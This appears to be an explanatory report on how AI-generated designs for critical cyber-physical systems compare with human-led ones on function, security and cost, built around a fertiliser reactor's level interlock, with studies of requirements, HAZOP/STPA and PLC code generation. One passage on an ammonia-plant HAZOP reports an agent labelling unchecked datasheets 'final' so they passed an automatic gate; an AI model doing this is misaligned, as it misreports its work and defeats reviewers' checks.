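# AI-generated and human-led design of critical cyber-physical systems: cost, security and functionality

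## What is being designed, and what a fair comparison requires

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control physical equipment, such as a chemical reactor, a power station or a water works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*. In one, the computational and physical parts together define how the system behaves. The other lists people among the interacting components, wording that Griffor, Greer and colleagues also use in *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Whether a control program is safe therefore also depends on the equipment it controls, such as tanks and valves, and on the operator.

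AI tools now produce many of the control programs, circuit descriptions, structural layouts and requirements that engineers used to write for cyber-physical systems. A generated design is one whose content came mainly from an AI tool. In human-led design, engineers make the main choices, with or without software help. Comparing the two on function, security and cost matters most for critical systems, whose failure can cause death, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a bank, where a failing AI model may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failing AI-enabled control system can cut off power or water.

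Chemical plants can fail far more violently. On 13 December 1994 the ammonium nitrate plant at a fertiliser complex in Port Neal, Iowa, exploded, killing four people and sending 18 to hospital. About 5,700 tons of ammonia escaped, and releases beyond the site continued for about six days, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Chemical Accident Investigation Report*. EPA concluded that the explosion began in the neutralizer, the vessel in which nitric acid and ammonia react. It blamed a lack of written procedures for safe operation rather than a faulty program, but the plant had moved to a new computer control system only months before. The engineers who connected the system had communicated very little with most operators, and some operators said they had received very little training on it.

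### One rule in a fertiliser reactor

The running example involves the same kind of vessel. It comes from *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool from the automation company ABB that turns written requirements into control diagrams. One of the test plants is a fictional one that makes ammonium nitrate. A language model wrote the plant's description, and experienced control engineers cross-checked it. One rule allows acid to flow into the reactor only while the level is above 20% and below 90%.

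A level transmitter, LT-104, measures how full the reactor is. Two valves, FV-101 and FV-102, admit the two feeds, and each has its own flow controller. A ratio controller, FFIC-102, keeps the two flows in proportion, and the level rule acts on that controller.

The program runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves. It works in scans: it reads all its inputs, runs the logic, writes its outputs and starts again, typically every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The level rule is an interlock, meaning logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. With $L$ for the measured level, each scan evaluates

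$$\text{permit} = (L > 20\%) \land (L < 90\%).$$

An engineer can build this from two alarms, one for a low level and one for a high level. An OR function combines them and a NOT function inverts the result, so acid may flow only if neither alarm is on.

A process engineer at a contractor writes the control narrative, the prose document that contains the rule. A control engineer at the automation vendor reads it and draws the diagram. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two hours for a section like this one, not counting extensive testing. Operators monitor the running plant on screens, and someone has to keep LT-104 calibrated.

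The rule leaves some cases unspecified. Read literally, it keeps acid out of an empty reactor, so something else must raise the level to 20% at start-up. It also doesn't cover a transmitter that sticks at 50% while the tank keeps filling. An experienced engineer would ask about both cases. A comparison should test whether an AI tool asks about them, guesses or ignores them.

### From requirements to approval

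Design starts with requirements, which are written into a specification that states what the design must do and must never do. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, an inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE maintained in 2003 that the findings still held. If they do, a tool that writes flawless programs from a flawed specification removes only the less common of these two causes.

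Engineers next do a hazard analysis, working out how each part can fail and what the consequences would be. For the reactor, they would ask what happens if LT-104 reads low, a valve sticks open, or the acid arrives contaminated. Nobody had completed such an analysis for the Port Neal ammonium nitrate plant.

The architecture step determines which safeguards exist and how independent they are. A second level sensor helps little if it feeds the same PLC program, which contains the wrong limit. The wrong limit is then a common-mode error, a single mistake that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. HSE's guidance page *Control systems* recommends physical separation, independent utilities and maintenance procedures, and diverse technology such as relief valves.

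Engineers need the control program only after that. If a function is built into a dedicated chip instead of a PLC, they write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, a text description that software turns into a digital circuit. Other engineers design the physical structure, which for the reactor means the vessel, its supports and its pipework. They choose shapes, materials and thicknesses that can carry the loads.

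Engineers check a controller in several ways. In a closed-loop simulation, the controller's outputs change a simulated plant, whose sensors then feed the controller, so engineers can fill the simulated reactor to 91% and see whether the acid valve shuts. Model checking automatically searches a program's possible behaviours for a violation of a stated property, such as "acid never flows when the reactor is more than 90% full". Colleagues review the diagrams, and the customer's team attends a factory acceptance test before the controller goes to site.

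Approval comes last, though a certifier may grant approval in principle, a finding that a concept meets the certifier's rules, before detailed design begins. The work continues once the plant is running, and changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the HSE incidents.

### Three kinds of tool

People use "AI design" for at least three kinds of software, and they fail in different ways.

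A numerical optimiser adjusts numbers in a description that a person has set up, looking for values that improve a score without breaking any limits. It cannot detect that the score is the wrong one, and it can need a great many trials. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a magnesium stent, a small expandable tube for arteries, whose geometry has about 1,650 adjustable values. A classical simplex search needs one simulation per value, plus one, before it can begin. At two hours per simulation, run one after another, that takes more than four months. Engineers normally avoid this by reducing the problem to a handful of parameters. Industrial shape optimisers such as Tosca instead move every point on the part's surface in small steps, which refines a design without changing its basic concept.

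A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can directly write an artefact such as a requirement, a PLC program or a circuit description. Spec2Control, for example, sends a section of narrative through a fixed chain of prompts, and ordinary code converts the LLM's answers into a diagram. No step tests the result on a simulated reactor.

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) adopts the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent calls a solver, reads the output, changes the input and tries again. Starostina and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra this role for the stent. It had the full results of every simulation to analyse, but a person still wrote the simulation set-up.

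One kind can also contain another. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs foundations for floating wind turbines. Two numerical optimisers shape and size the foundation, while the language model interprets the requirements and responds when a tool fails. If such a design is lighter than an engineer's, the weight saving may come from the optimisers, which the engineer could also have run.

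### How much people still do

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, distinguish four degrees of autonomy, on the pattern of the levels for self-driving cars. For the reactor rule they would look roughly like this:

| Degree | Who does what with the level interlock |
|---|---|
| Assisted | The engineer writes it; the model improves the wording or layout |
| Guided | The model proposes logic; the engineer approves each proposal |
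| Supervised | The model produces the whole diagram; the engineer monitors and corrects |
| Fully automated | The diagram goes into use with no human review |

A system that generates designs unattended can still belong in the "supervised" row rather than the last one. Koziolek and colleagues ran their tests without human intervention, but they expect an engineer to review each section in actual use, for an estimated median of 42.8 minutes. In circuit design, *From Pragmas to Partners* (2026) uses a scale from L0 to L5 and places the systems of early 2026 mostly at L1 to L2. At L1, people still implement and validate every change. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) forecasts that chip engineers will move from writing code towards specifying intent and overseeing sign-off.

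A more capable model is not necessarily more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and defines its levels by the user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lists these roles as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues observed a similar difference in roles at an aerospace manufacturer, where two engineers used the same agent for the same load-processing task. One approved a plan, delegated the whole task and checked the files at the end. The other asked for one step at a time and inspected each result. Their outputs were identical. Two engineers are too few to generalize from, but the example shows that knowing which tool was used is not enough to determine how much the human did.

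How much autonomy is tolerable depends on what is at stake. Otten and colleagues put highly autonomous tools that directly affect control logic in their highest risk class. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, add that it also depends on the product, its application and how close the design is to production. They also note that as tools make fewer errors, people will probably check less, so each remaining error becomes more likely to go unnoticed.

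### Function, security and cost

Function means that a design does what its specification requires and nothing that it forbids. Studies measure this in different ways, so their results are not interchangeable. Some run the program against a simulated plant and count the tests it passes, while others use model checking to prove that it has a particular property. Studies of structures may check whether computed loads stay within allowable limits. Others compare the design with a reference solution, as Koziolek and colleagues did when they reported 98.6% correct connections. A diagram that matches its reference almost everywhere can still be dangerous if the one wrong connection is on an acid valve.

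Security is how well the design withstands someone trying to make it misbehave. Researchers often count flaws by type, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. They may also look for implicit security obligations, which are protections that a safe design needs but the functional specification does not state. For example, the reactor narrative sets the upper limit at 90%. If it does not specify who may change that limit, a program that lets anyone on the plant network raise it to 99% still passes every functional test.

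Cost can mean design cost, build cost or whole-life cost. Design cost consists of engineers' hours and AI fees. The fees can be tiny, such as US$19 of model calls for the stent and about US$0.63 for one section of control narrative. Yu and colleagues report build cost as steel and capital cost per unit of power. Whole-life cost, which adds operation, maintenance, later changes and failures, is harder to obtain. Reducing one of these costs can easily raise another.

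### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, both sides need the same brief, tools and checks, and their designs must have reached the same stage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has a similar rule for human baselines in general: people should get the same tasks, instructions, response format and external tools as the AI system. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report how many people took part, how much time they had, and any important differences from the AI's test. Neither document is about engineering, but none of these requirements is specific to its field.

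The stent study comes close to meeting the conditions. The agent and the optimiser, Tosca, began from the same design with 15 simulations each. The agent lowered its strain measure by 32%, while Tosca improved the original by a tenth before it stalled. This is good evidence of how an agent compares with an optimiser, but it provides no evidence of how an agent compares with an engineer, because no engineer was given the same 15 simulations.

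Yu and colleagues compare their AI-generated foundation with that of TuQiang, a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The generated foundation uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt, but it had reached only approval in principle, and detailed design may well add steel. The briefs also differed, because Yu and colleagues calibrated the agent's scoring functions on 11 existing projects, including TuQiang. The agent therefore started with the measurements of the design it had to beat, while the TuQiang team had no such target.

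A fair comparison gives the agent and the engineer the same opportunities to test and repair their designs, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If the agent may run its PLC program on a simulated reactor 20 times and repair it after each failure, while the engineer hands in a first draft, the result measures the value of the simulator as much as that of the agent.

The most common substitute for a human baseline is an expert reference solution. The ABB team prepared diagrams for all 65 narrative sections in their dataset, and subject-matter experts reviewed them. These diagrams are a sound standard of correctness, but they do not show how often an engineer working alone to a deadline would depart from them. The tool's score of 98.6% on connections would look excellent if engineers scored 95% on the same connections, but worrying if they scored 99.9%. Engineers would also lose points for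 harmless reasons, since most of the mismatched blocks that scripts flagged in the generated diagrams stemmed from gaps or ambiguities in the narrative. No one timed the manual work. Koziolek and colleagues estimated that it would take two to three times as long as the review, and the review time was itself an estimate.

In the aerospace study, the reference is even further from unaided human work. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues took the output of the engineer who had delegated the task to the agent, had a company expert check it, and used it as the ground truth for ten more runs of the agent. All ten passed, which shows that the agent is consistent on that task. Because the agent had produced the reference, the score doesn't measure how well an engineer would have done without the agent.

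Proper baselines are scarce elsewhere too. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Details of the AI side are often missing as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined published evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one then available. Spec2Control's figures come from GPT-5 in 2025 and the stent result from GPT-6 Astra in late 2026, so any comparison between them would involve two generations of model as well as two kinds of engineering.

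For the reactor, a fair test would give a group of control engineers the same narrative section and function-block library as the tool, with a recorded time allowance. Every diagram would then go through the same closed-loop simulation and security review, and the assessors would not know which diagrams a person drew. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call for a related experiment, in which each engineer works both with and without the agent while researchers record accuracy, completion time and confidence.

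## Writing requirements, analysing hazards and choosing an architecture

Spec2Control starts from a control narrative that a process engineer has already written. Earlier in a project, engineers have only a need, such as "make ammonium nitrate without overfilling the reactor". They turn needs into requirements, statements precise enough to test, for example "the acid valve shall be fully closed within 12 seconds of the level reaching 90%".

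A language model can easily write that sentence when the user describes the system and asks for one piece of the specification at a time. Choosing the 12-second figure is harder. An engineer on site can find out that full feed raises the level by, say, 0.2% a second and that the valve takes ten seconds to close. Twelve seconds is then achievable even with a one-second scan, and the level rises by at most another 2.4%, which the vessel can hold. Without those site figures, a model can only ask for them or supply a plausible number.

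### Requirements that resemble an expert's

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated specification text with text by experts. The expert text came from a full set of documents for Bull Dog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University had invented the vehicle and written its documents to teach systems engineering. The researchers split the documents into 52 passages of a paragraph or two and wrote a prompt for each. Every prompt included the same description of the vehicle and some of its missions, and an instruction to write as a systems engineer with over 30 years' experience. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude then wrote the passages, with no extra training for the task.

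To measure the resemblance, the researchers used MAUVE, an algorithm that treats each body of text as a probability distribution. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of human and generated text that fall into the $i$-th group of similar passages. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

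| Prompt | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| More specific content | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Length limit added | 0.9932 | 0.9749 | 0.9137 |

Almost all of the jump in scores came from telling the models how long each answer should be, a length the researchers took from the expert's passage. Topcu and colleagues conclude that only an expert could steer a model to such answers, but the scores are better evidence that MAUVE is sensitive to length. GPT-4 also came last, although it is generally more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method doesn't check whether numbers are correct, so a specification with the wrong limit can score as well as one with the right limit.

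Two people then read the highest-scoring set, Claude's, against the originals, and a third combined their findings into three failure modes.

The most common example of *premature requirements definition* is a firm "shall" statement in a document that should only describe needs. Over half the answers to 35 questions of this kind contained one. When asked for an environmental attribute, Claude required operation from −20 to +60 °C, in sandstorms and in "adverse weather". The experts had required only compliance with environmental law and treaties. However, the prompt, "Other System Attribute (OSA) for Environmental", was vague, and an engineer who saw nothing else might have misread it too.

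*Unsubstantiated estimates* are figures with no analysis behind them. Claude estimated the cost of one vehicle at up to $383 million, compared with the experts' $0.6 million, and the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, compared with their $3.5 billion. Both answers were in the proper format, including the fiscal year, but a fleet can't cost less than one of its vehicles. Each prompt ran separately, so the model did not have its first answer when it produced the second.

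The last failure mode is a *propensity to overspecify*, adding demands that nobody asked for and that may be impossible to test. For logistics the experts chose operational availability,

$$A=\frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures}+\text{repair time}+\text{logistics delay}},$$

with each term an average, and required it to exceed 0.80. Claude instead required 96 hours of operation without resupply, a figure with no source in the prompt. For protecting troops, the experts set a 95% chance of detecting a mine. Claude's version covered soldiers, civilians and infrastructure, and threats from terrorism to disease.

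Some answers were good. Claude summarised the vehicle's purpose acceptably, and when asked about transport it listed ships, aircraft and helicopters, whose vibration and size limits a designer might want to consider early. However, the study used one teaching example and ran each prompt once, the readers knew that a model had written the text, and the models tested are long out of date. A current agent could keep track of both cost figures and run a cost model, which ought to remove contradictions like the one above, but it would still need the site's data.

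### Unsafe control actions in the reactor

Hazard analysis often exposes missing requirements. One widely used method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its steps, which for the reactor are roughly as follows.

The analyst starts with losses, such as injury or a toxic release, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the hazards include an overfull reactor and feeds in the wrong proportion. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of what commands what. The PLC permits or blocks acid, LT-104 sends back a level, and an operator can intervene. Each controller has a process model, its representation of the plant's current state. The PLC's process model for this rule is a single number, $L$.

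The third step examines every control action for four ways in which it could cause a hazard:

| Type of unsafe action | "Permit acid" in the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not providing it | Acid stays off while ammonia keeps flowing, and the mixture drifts out of proportion |
| Providing it | Acid flows although the true level is above 90% |
| Wrong time or order | At start-up, acid arrives before the ammonia feed is running |
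| Stopping too soon or lasting too long | The level hovers around 20%, the permit flickers, and the feed never settles |

In the last step, the analyst goes through the control loop to find out how each of these could happen. Acid could flow when the level is above 90% because LT-104 is stuck at 50%, or because someone has raised the limit. The first case leads to a new constraint that acid must stop when the true level reaches 90%, even if LT-104 has failed. The original rule can't satisfy this constraint because $L$ is its only measurement of the level. The reactor therefore needs a second, independent measurement.

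STPA is thorough but tedious, so it is attractive to automate. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a language model write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type. The model must fill each slot with a concrete case or justify leaving it empty, and then write a constraint for every case. The analysis therefore can't omit the flickering permit merely because the model didn't generate it unprompted.

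However, a slot exists only for actions in the control structure. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to list all the sensors or actuators in a specification. Repeating the request helped at first, but recall levelled off at about 92%. At that rate, a list for a plant with 100 such devices would omit about eight, and the analysis would not cover them. The specification may also be incomplete. For example, an engineer who walks round the plant may find an undocumented hand-operated bypass around the acid valve.

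Tetteh and colleagues also run eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. The tool won't issue a PDF report until the analysis passes or an engineer records a reason for overriding it. These checks concern form, so a clear, measurable constraint that specifies the wrong level would pass.

### Generated and expert hazard analyses

Chemical companies more often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines each section of the plant and asks what would happen if, say, the flow were too high, too low or reversed. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same piping diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only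 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. As with Bull Dog, resemblance to expert text was weak evidence that the content was right. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, and even if 37% of them were valid, about 22 would be wrong.

The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards. For the reactor, that would mean telling an operator to watch the level instead of fitting a device that shuts the valve automatically. Port Neal shows that procedures matter, but they are a weak substitute for automatic shutoff.

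GPT-4o is an old model, so the results from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, are more informative. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on industrial hazard analyses for cars. All 3,000 cases in the dataset involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, in different traffic and weather. Given a scenario and three worked examples, a model had to describe the hazardous event, the harm and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability, meaning how well people can still avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, converts those ratings into a safety integrity level, which determines how strict the later requirements are.

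Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but they did far worse at reproducing the experts' chain of cause and effect, where no model scored above 0.200 out of 1. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as plausible, which seems fair because a plausible narrative can still be incorrect. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers.

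The best combination of model and prompt chose the correct integrity level in 53.3% of cases. Two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90% of them before settling their differences. Their agreement is an imperfect human baseline because they were checking existing answers, but the gap is wide. The best macro-F1, a score that weights rare and common levels equally, was only 0.261.

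When the nine models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of cases that needed a safety integrity level but received none, a dangerous error, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The models erred mainly because the hazard description lacked context and because they misjudged controllability. For the reactor, the equivalent question is whether an operator could notice the rising level and close the acid valve by hand in time. The answer depends on how many people are on shift and how far away the valve is, which is again site knowledge.

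Language models can help with hazard analysis. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), Xu used ChatGPT to list failure modes and found some that human analysts had missed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their tool on real-world STPA models made by engineers and researchers. They report that it completed STPA tasks accurately and with less human effort. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a study of STPA on an emergency brake and an electricity management system, concludes that ChatGPT alone may be too unreliable but could outperform experts if people carefully design how they work with it.

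These results are compatible. A generated list is much more valuable as an addition to an expert's list than as a replacement for it, because a missed hazard can kill people, while a false suggestion wastes some of the reviewer's time. It probably helps if the experts write their list first, since a finished draft may discourage them from looking further.

Agents can now produce this material for a whole plant. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) includes a HAZOP for an ammonia plant, with 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. The agent rated the risks on an assumed matrix rather than a real company's own. Every entry is marked "proposed" because no HAZOP team has met to consider it. More worryingly, a reviewer found that the equipment datasheets were labelled "final", which got them through an automatic gate, although the project's rules required them to stay drafts until someone had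 checked them.

### Good parts and a faulty whole

Architecture includes how a system is divided into parts and what passes between them. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an agent that designed simple processors, using reasoning models such as Gemini Pro for planning and debugging and cheaper models such as GPT-5-mini for routine code. The agent began with a blueprint that listed every component, its connections and its dependencies. For each component, it wrote RTL code and a test, ran the test, and proposed a repair if the component failed. An engineer approved each repair and stepped in when the agent ran out of attempts. The agent then joined the components and compared the processor's registers and memory, instruction by instruction, with the values expected by a Python model.

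The agent handled individual components well, but the assembled processors failed. The decoder and the execution units used different binary codes for the same instructions. Some connected modules used different data widths. The instruction memory had no program file, and once Mohammed supplied one, more width mismatches appeared.

Mohammed calls this a "semantic cohesion gap". It arose partly because early versions of the blueprint often omitted the instruction set or contradicted themselves. Each module could then pass its own test while relying on a different assumption from the module next to it. Fixing this took one shared definition of the instructions and data widths, and a good deal of human debugging. One of the two processors eventually ran on a programmable chip.

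The same thing could happen in the reactor interlock, which permits acid when neither alarm is on. Suppose each module works as its designer intended, but the high-level alarm module sends 1 to mean "healthy" while the interlock reads 1 as "alarm". At a level of 50%, the interlock registers an alarm and blocks the acid. At 95%, the signal drops to 0, the interlock registers no alarm, and acid flows.

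Mohammed's case study is a strong argument for testing the assembled system and for having a person settle the shared definitions before any module exists. It can't establish that agents are worse than people at composition, because engineers also make interface mistakes and no human team built the same processors for comparison. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes.

### Choosing between the best trade-offs

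Several architectures would satisfy the new constraint on the reactor. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Level protection | Added cost | Chance of failing when needed | False shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-104 alone | $0 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Second transmitter, same PLC | $15,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |
| One separate switch that closes the valve | $12,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
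| Two separate switches, either closes it | $25,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Three separate switches, any two close it | $40,000 | 1 in 700 | 0.1 |

An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If lower values of the criteria $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are better, $a$ dominates $b$ when

$$f_i(a)\le f_i(b)\ \text{for all } i,\quad\text{and}\quad f_j(a)<f_j(b)\ \text{for some } j.$$

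The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. A program can find it in a short list by comparing every pair. The single switch dominates the second transmitter, because it costs less, fails less often and causes no more false shutdowns. No other option in the table is dominated, so four remain. LT-104 alone remains because it is the cheapest, but it violates the new constraint, so the engineer has to remove it by applying the constraint as a hard limit.

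Evaluating the options is the most demanding part of searching a large design space. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing sensors for a ground robot from $2^{13}=8{,}192$ possible combinations. Mathematical models that take little computation reduced these to 92 Pareto-optimal candidates, and only seven went through full simulation. A value function, which combines the criteria into one score according to the stakeholder's priorities, then selected the final combination. This method avoids simulating nearly all the combinations, but a good one that the mathematical models underrate is never simulated.

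Everything up to the value function is calculation. For the reactor, one could add up a yearly cost,

$$C=\frac{K}{10}+2000\,s+0.1\,p\,H,$$

where $K$ is the added cost in dollars, spread over ten years, $s$ is the number of false shutdowns a year at $2,000 each, and $p$ is the chance that the protection fails when needed, which happens once in ten years. $H$ is the harm from an overfilled reactor, in dollars. If $H$ is $500,000, the single switch is cheapest, at $2,100 a year. If $H$ is $5 million, two switches win at $3,600 a year, against $6,600 for one. The choice flips at about $1.7 million.

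Engineers can estimate the repair costs within $H$, but $H$ also has to include injuries and deaths, and no measurement determines how much money to spend on preventing those. The plant's owner and the people who work beside the reactor may well disagree about the amount. Van der Leeuw, Vasenev and Goosen (2026), in *Architecting Cyber-Physical Systems; a Multi-Objective Approach with Security as a Key Quality*, report that the appetite for risk may differ significantly even among the customers of one maker of parcel-handling systems. They recommend setting measurable objectives and using the same ones to assess risks and to choose between architectures, though they had no suitable project on which to test the trade-off part of their method.

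A language model can suggest further options, fill in the table and do the arithmetic. It will also produce a value for $H$ if asked. Unless someone with the authority to set $H$ has done so, the model's guess determines how much protection the reactor gets. The choice of columns matters as much as the weights. None of the five options restricts who may change the 90% limit, but the table has no column for security, so this omission doesn't lower their scores.

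## Generating control programs

Once a project has settled its safeguards, someone has to write the program that the PLC will run. Engineers often use Structured Text, one of the languages in the international standard IEC 61131-3. In that language the reactor-level rule takes four lines:

```
LowAlarm  := Level <= 20.0;
HighAlarm := Level >= 90.0;
Permit    := NOT (LowAlarm OR HighAlarm);
AcidValve := AcidRequest AND Permit;
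```

The sign `:=` stores the value on its right under the name on its left. At the start of each scan the PLC copies LT-104's reading into `Level`. It then works down the lines and sends `AcidValve` to the plant at the end. If a scan lasts half a second and the level rises by 0.2% a second, three scans might look like this:

| Scan | Level | HighAlarm | Permit | Command to acid valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
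| 1 | 89.9% | false | true | open |
| 2 | 90.0% | true | false | close |
| 3 | 90.1% | true | false | close |

The order of the lines matters. If the third line came first, `Permit` would depend on the alarms from the previous scan, and the valve would receive its command half a second late. That delay would add only 0.1% to the level in this reactor.

Many programs also carry information from one scan to the next. If the level hovers around 90%, the four lines above open and close the valve over and over. An engineer might therefore replace the last line with an on-delay timer, here named `Steady`:

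```
Steady(IN := Permit, PT := T#3s);
AcidValve := AcidRequest AND Steady.Q;
```

The timer's output `Q` becomes true only after `Permit` has been true for three continuous seconds, and becomes false as soon as `Permit` does. The valve therefore still closes at once but reopens only after the delay. At a level of 89%, the valve can now be open or closed, depending on what happened just before, so a proper test has to run the program through a sequence of scans.

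### From compiling to checking

LLM4PLC, from 2024, was an early attempt to generate control programs reliably. It put a language model in a loop with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, while a user guided the repairs. According to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC, also from 2024, divided the work among several agents. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) report in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* that it formally verified up to 68.8% of its results on 23 tasks. *AutoPLC* (2024) reached 78% on the same tasks.

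These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the marking was unreliable. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, had PLC engineers audit a set of 117 tasks from Agents4PLC. The engineers found faulty marking criteria in 43 of them, and after further review the team revised 53. On the revised set, GPT-5.5 passed 78.6% of tasks inside Agents4PLC and 82.1% inside SemaPLC, the team's own tool. The pass mark is also lenient, since a program needs to satisfy only 80% of a task's properties.

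Generated programs may also fail to compile, since each PLC manufacturer has its own dialect. For Mitsubishi Electric controllers, Kersting and colleagues found that 56% of GPT-5's programs compiled without reference material and 87% when the tool supplied relevant passages from the manuals. A far smaller model that they had trained on this dialect reached 86% with the same help, but its programs often lacked coherent logic, and some contained empty arrays that did nothing. The compile rate alone would have made the two models look equally good. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which 84% of generated programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly.

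Most of these tools generate code on request but keep no lasting knowledge of the plant. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that also loads information about the specific plant and can explain and debug programs in a chat. The engineer controls every step with real-world effects.

### From narrative to diagram

Spec2Control produces function block diagrams instead of text. In such a diagram, boxes stand for sensors, valves or calculations, and lines carry signals between them. Most boxes come from a library of tested components, which the engineer connects and configures. Koziolek and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. For the ammonium nitrate reactor, their prototype works roughly like this:

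| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Choose to process the narrative section by section | User |
| 2. Extraction | Pull out the reactor section, 3,826 characters that name 10 devices | Fixed code, with an optional summary by a model |
| 3. Context | Find the block types and control strategy that the section needs | Language model |
| 4. Generation | Create blocks, connections, settings, interlocks and alarms | Language model |
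| 5. Conversion | Turn the model's notation into a diagram and arrange it on the page | Fixed code |
| 6. Engineering | Inspect, correct, extend and test the diagram | Engineer |
| 7. Operation | Run the logic scan by scan | Controller |

In step 3, the model selects a control strategy from a list of common ones. For the reactor, it selects ratio control, which requires a ratio block for FFIC-102 and two PID blocks. PID blocks are standard controllers that adjust a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target. The model also determines that LT-104 needs an analog input block, which has settings for low and high alarms. It then receives the definitions of these blocks and a pattern for connecting them, so it can use the correct names for their inputs.

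Step 4 is a chain of smaller prompts. The model first creates the blocks and names them after the devices, then connects them and fills in settings. Two more prompts cover interlocks and alarms. Finally, the same model checks whether the result is complete and well formed. This can catch omissions, but it is not an independent check of the logic.

The model writes all this in a compact notation without coordinates. Fixed code adds the positions of the boxes and the routes of the lines, which are tedious to work out and don't affect how the plant behaves. The finished reactor diagram has 11 function blocks, 3 logic functions, 11 variables, 32 connections and 24 settings.

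Koziolek and colleagues argue that this method is safer than general code generation because the model can't write a faulty PID algorithm if it only places a tested one. That seems right, but the model can still choose the wrong block, connect the wrong signal or set the wrong number. It also has much more freedom when it writes the "glue logic" between blocks, such as Boolean expressions and timers.

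### The 98.6% and the unscored interlock

Koziolek and colleagues ran GPT-5 on all 65 sections and compared the results with the expert-reviewed diagrams:

| What they scored | Correct |
|---|---|
| Control strategy identified | 100% |
| Blocks for the strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections for the strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 168 of 173 (97.1%) |

One error was a missing block for a control valve in a paper mill. Another was a wrong connection to a ratio controller, and in a third the model wrongly fed a valve's feedback signal into a PID controller. In the five alarm errors, the model either added values that were not in the narrative or left out values that the narrative specified. An invented alarm level is easy to miss in review because it looks like any other setting.

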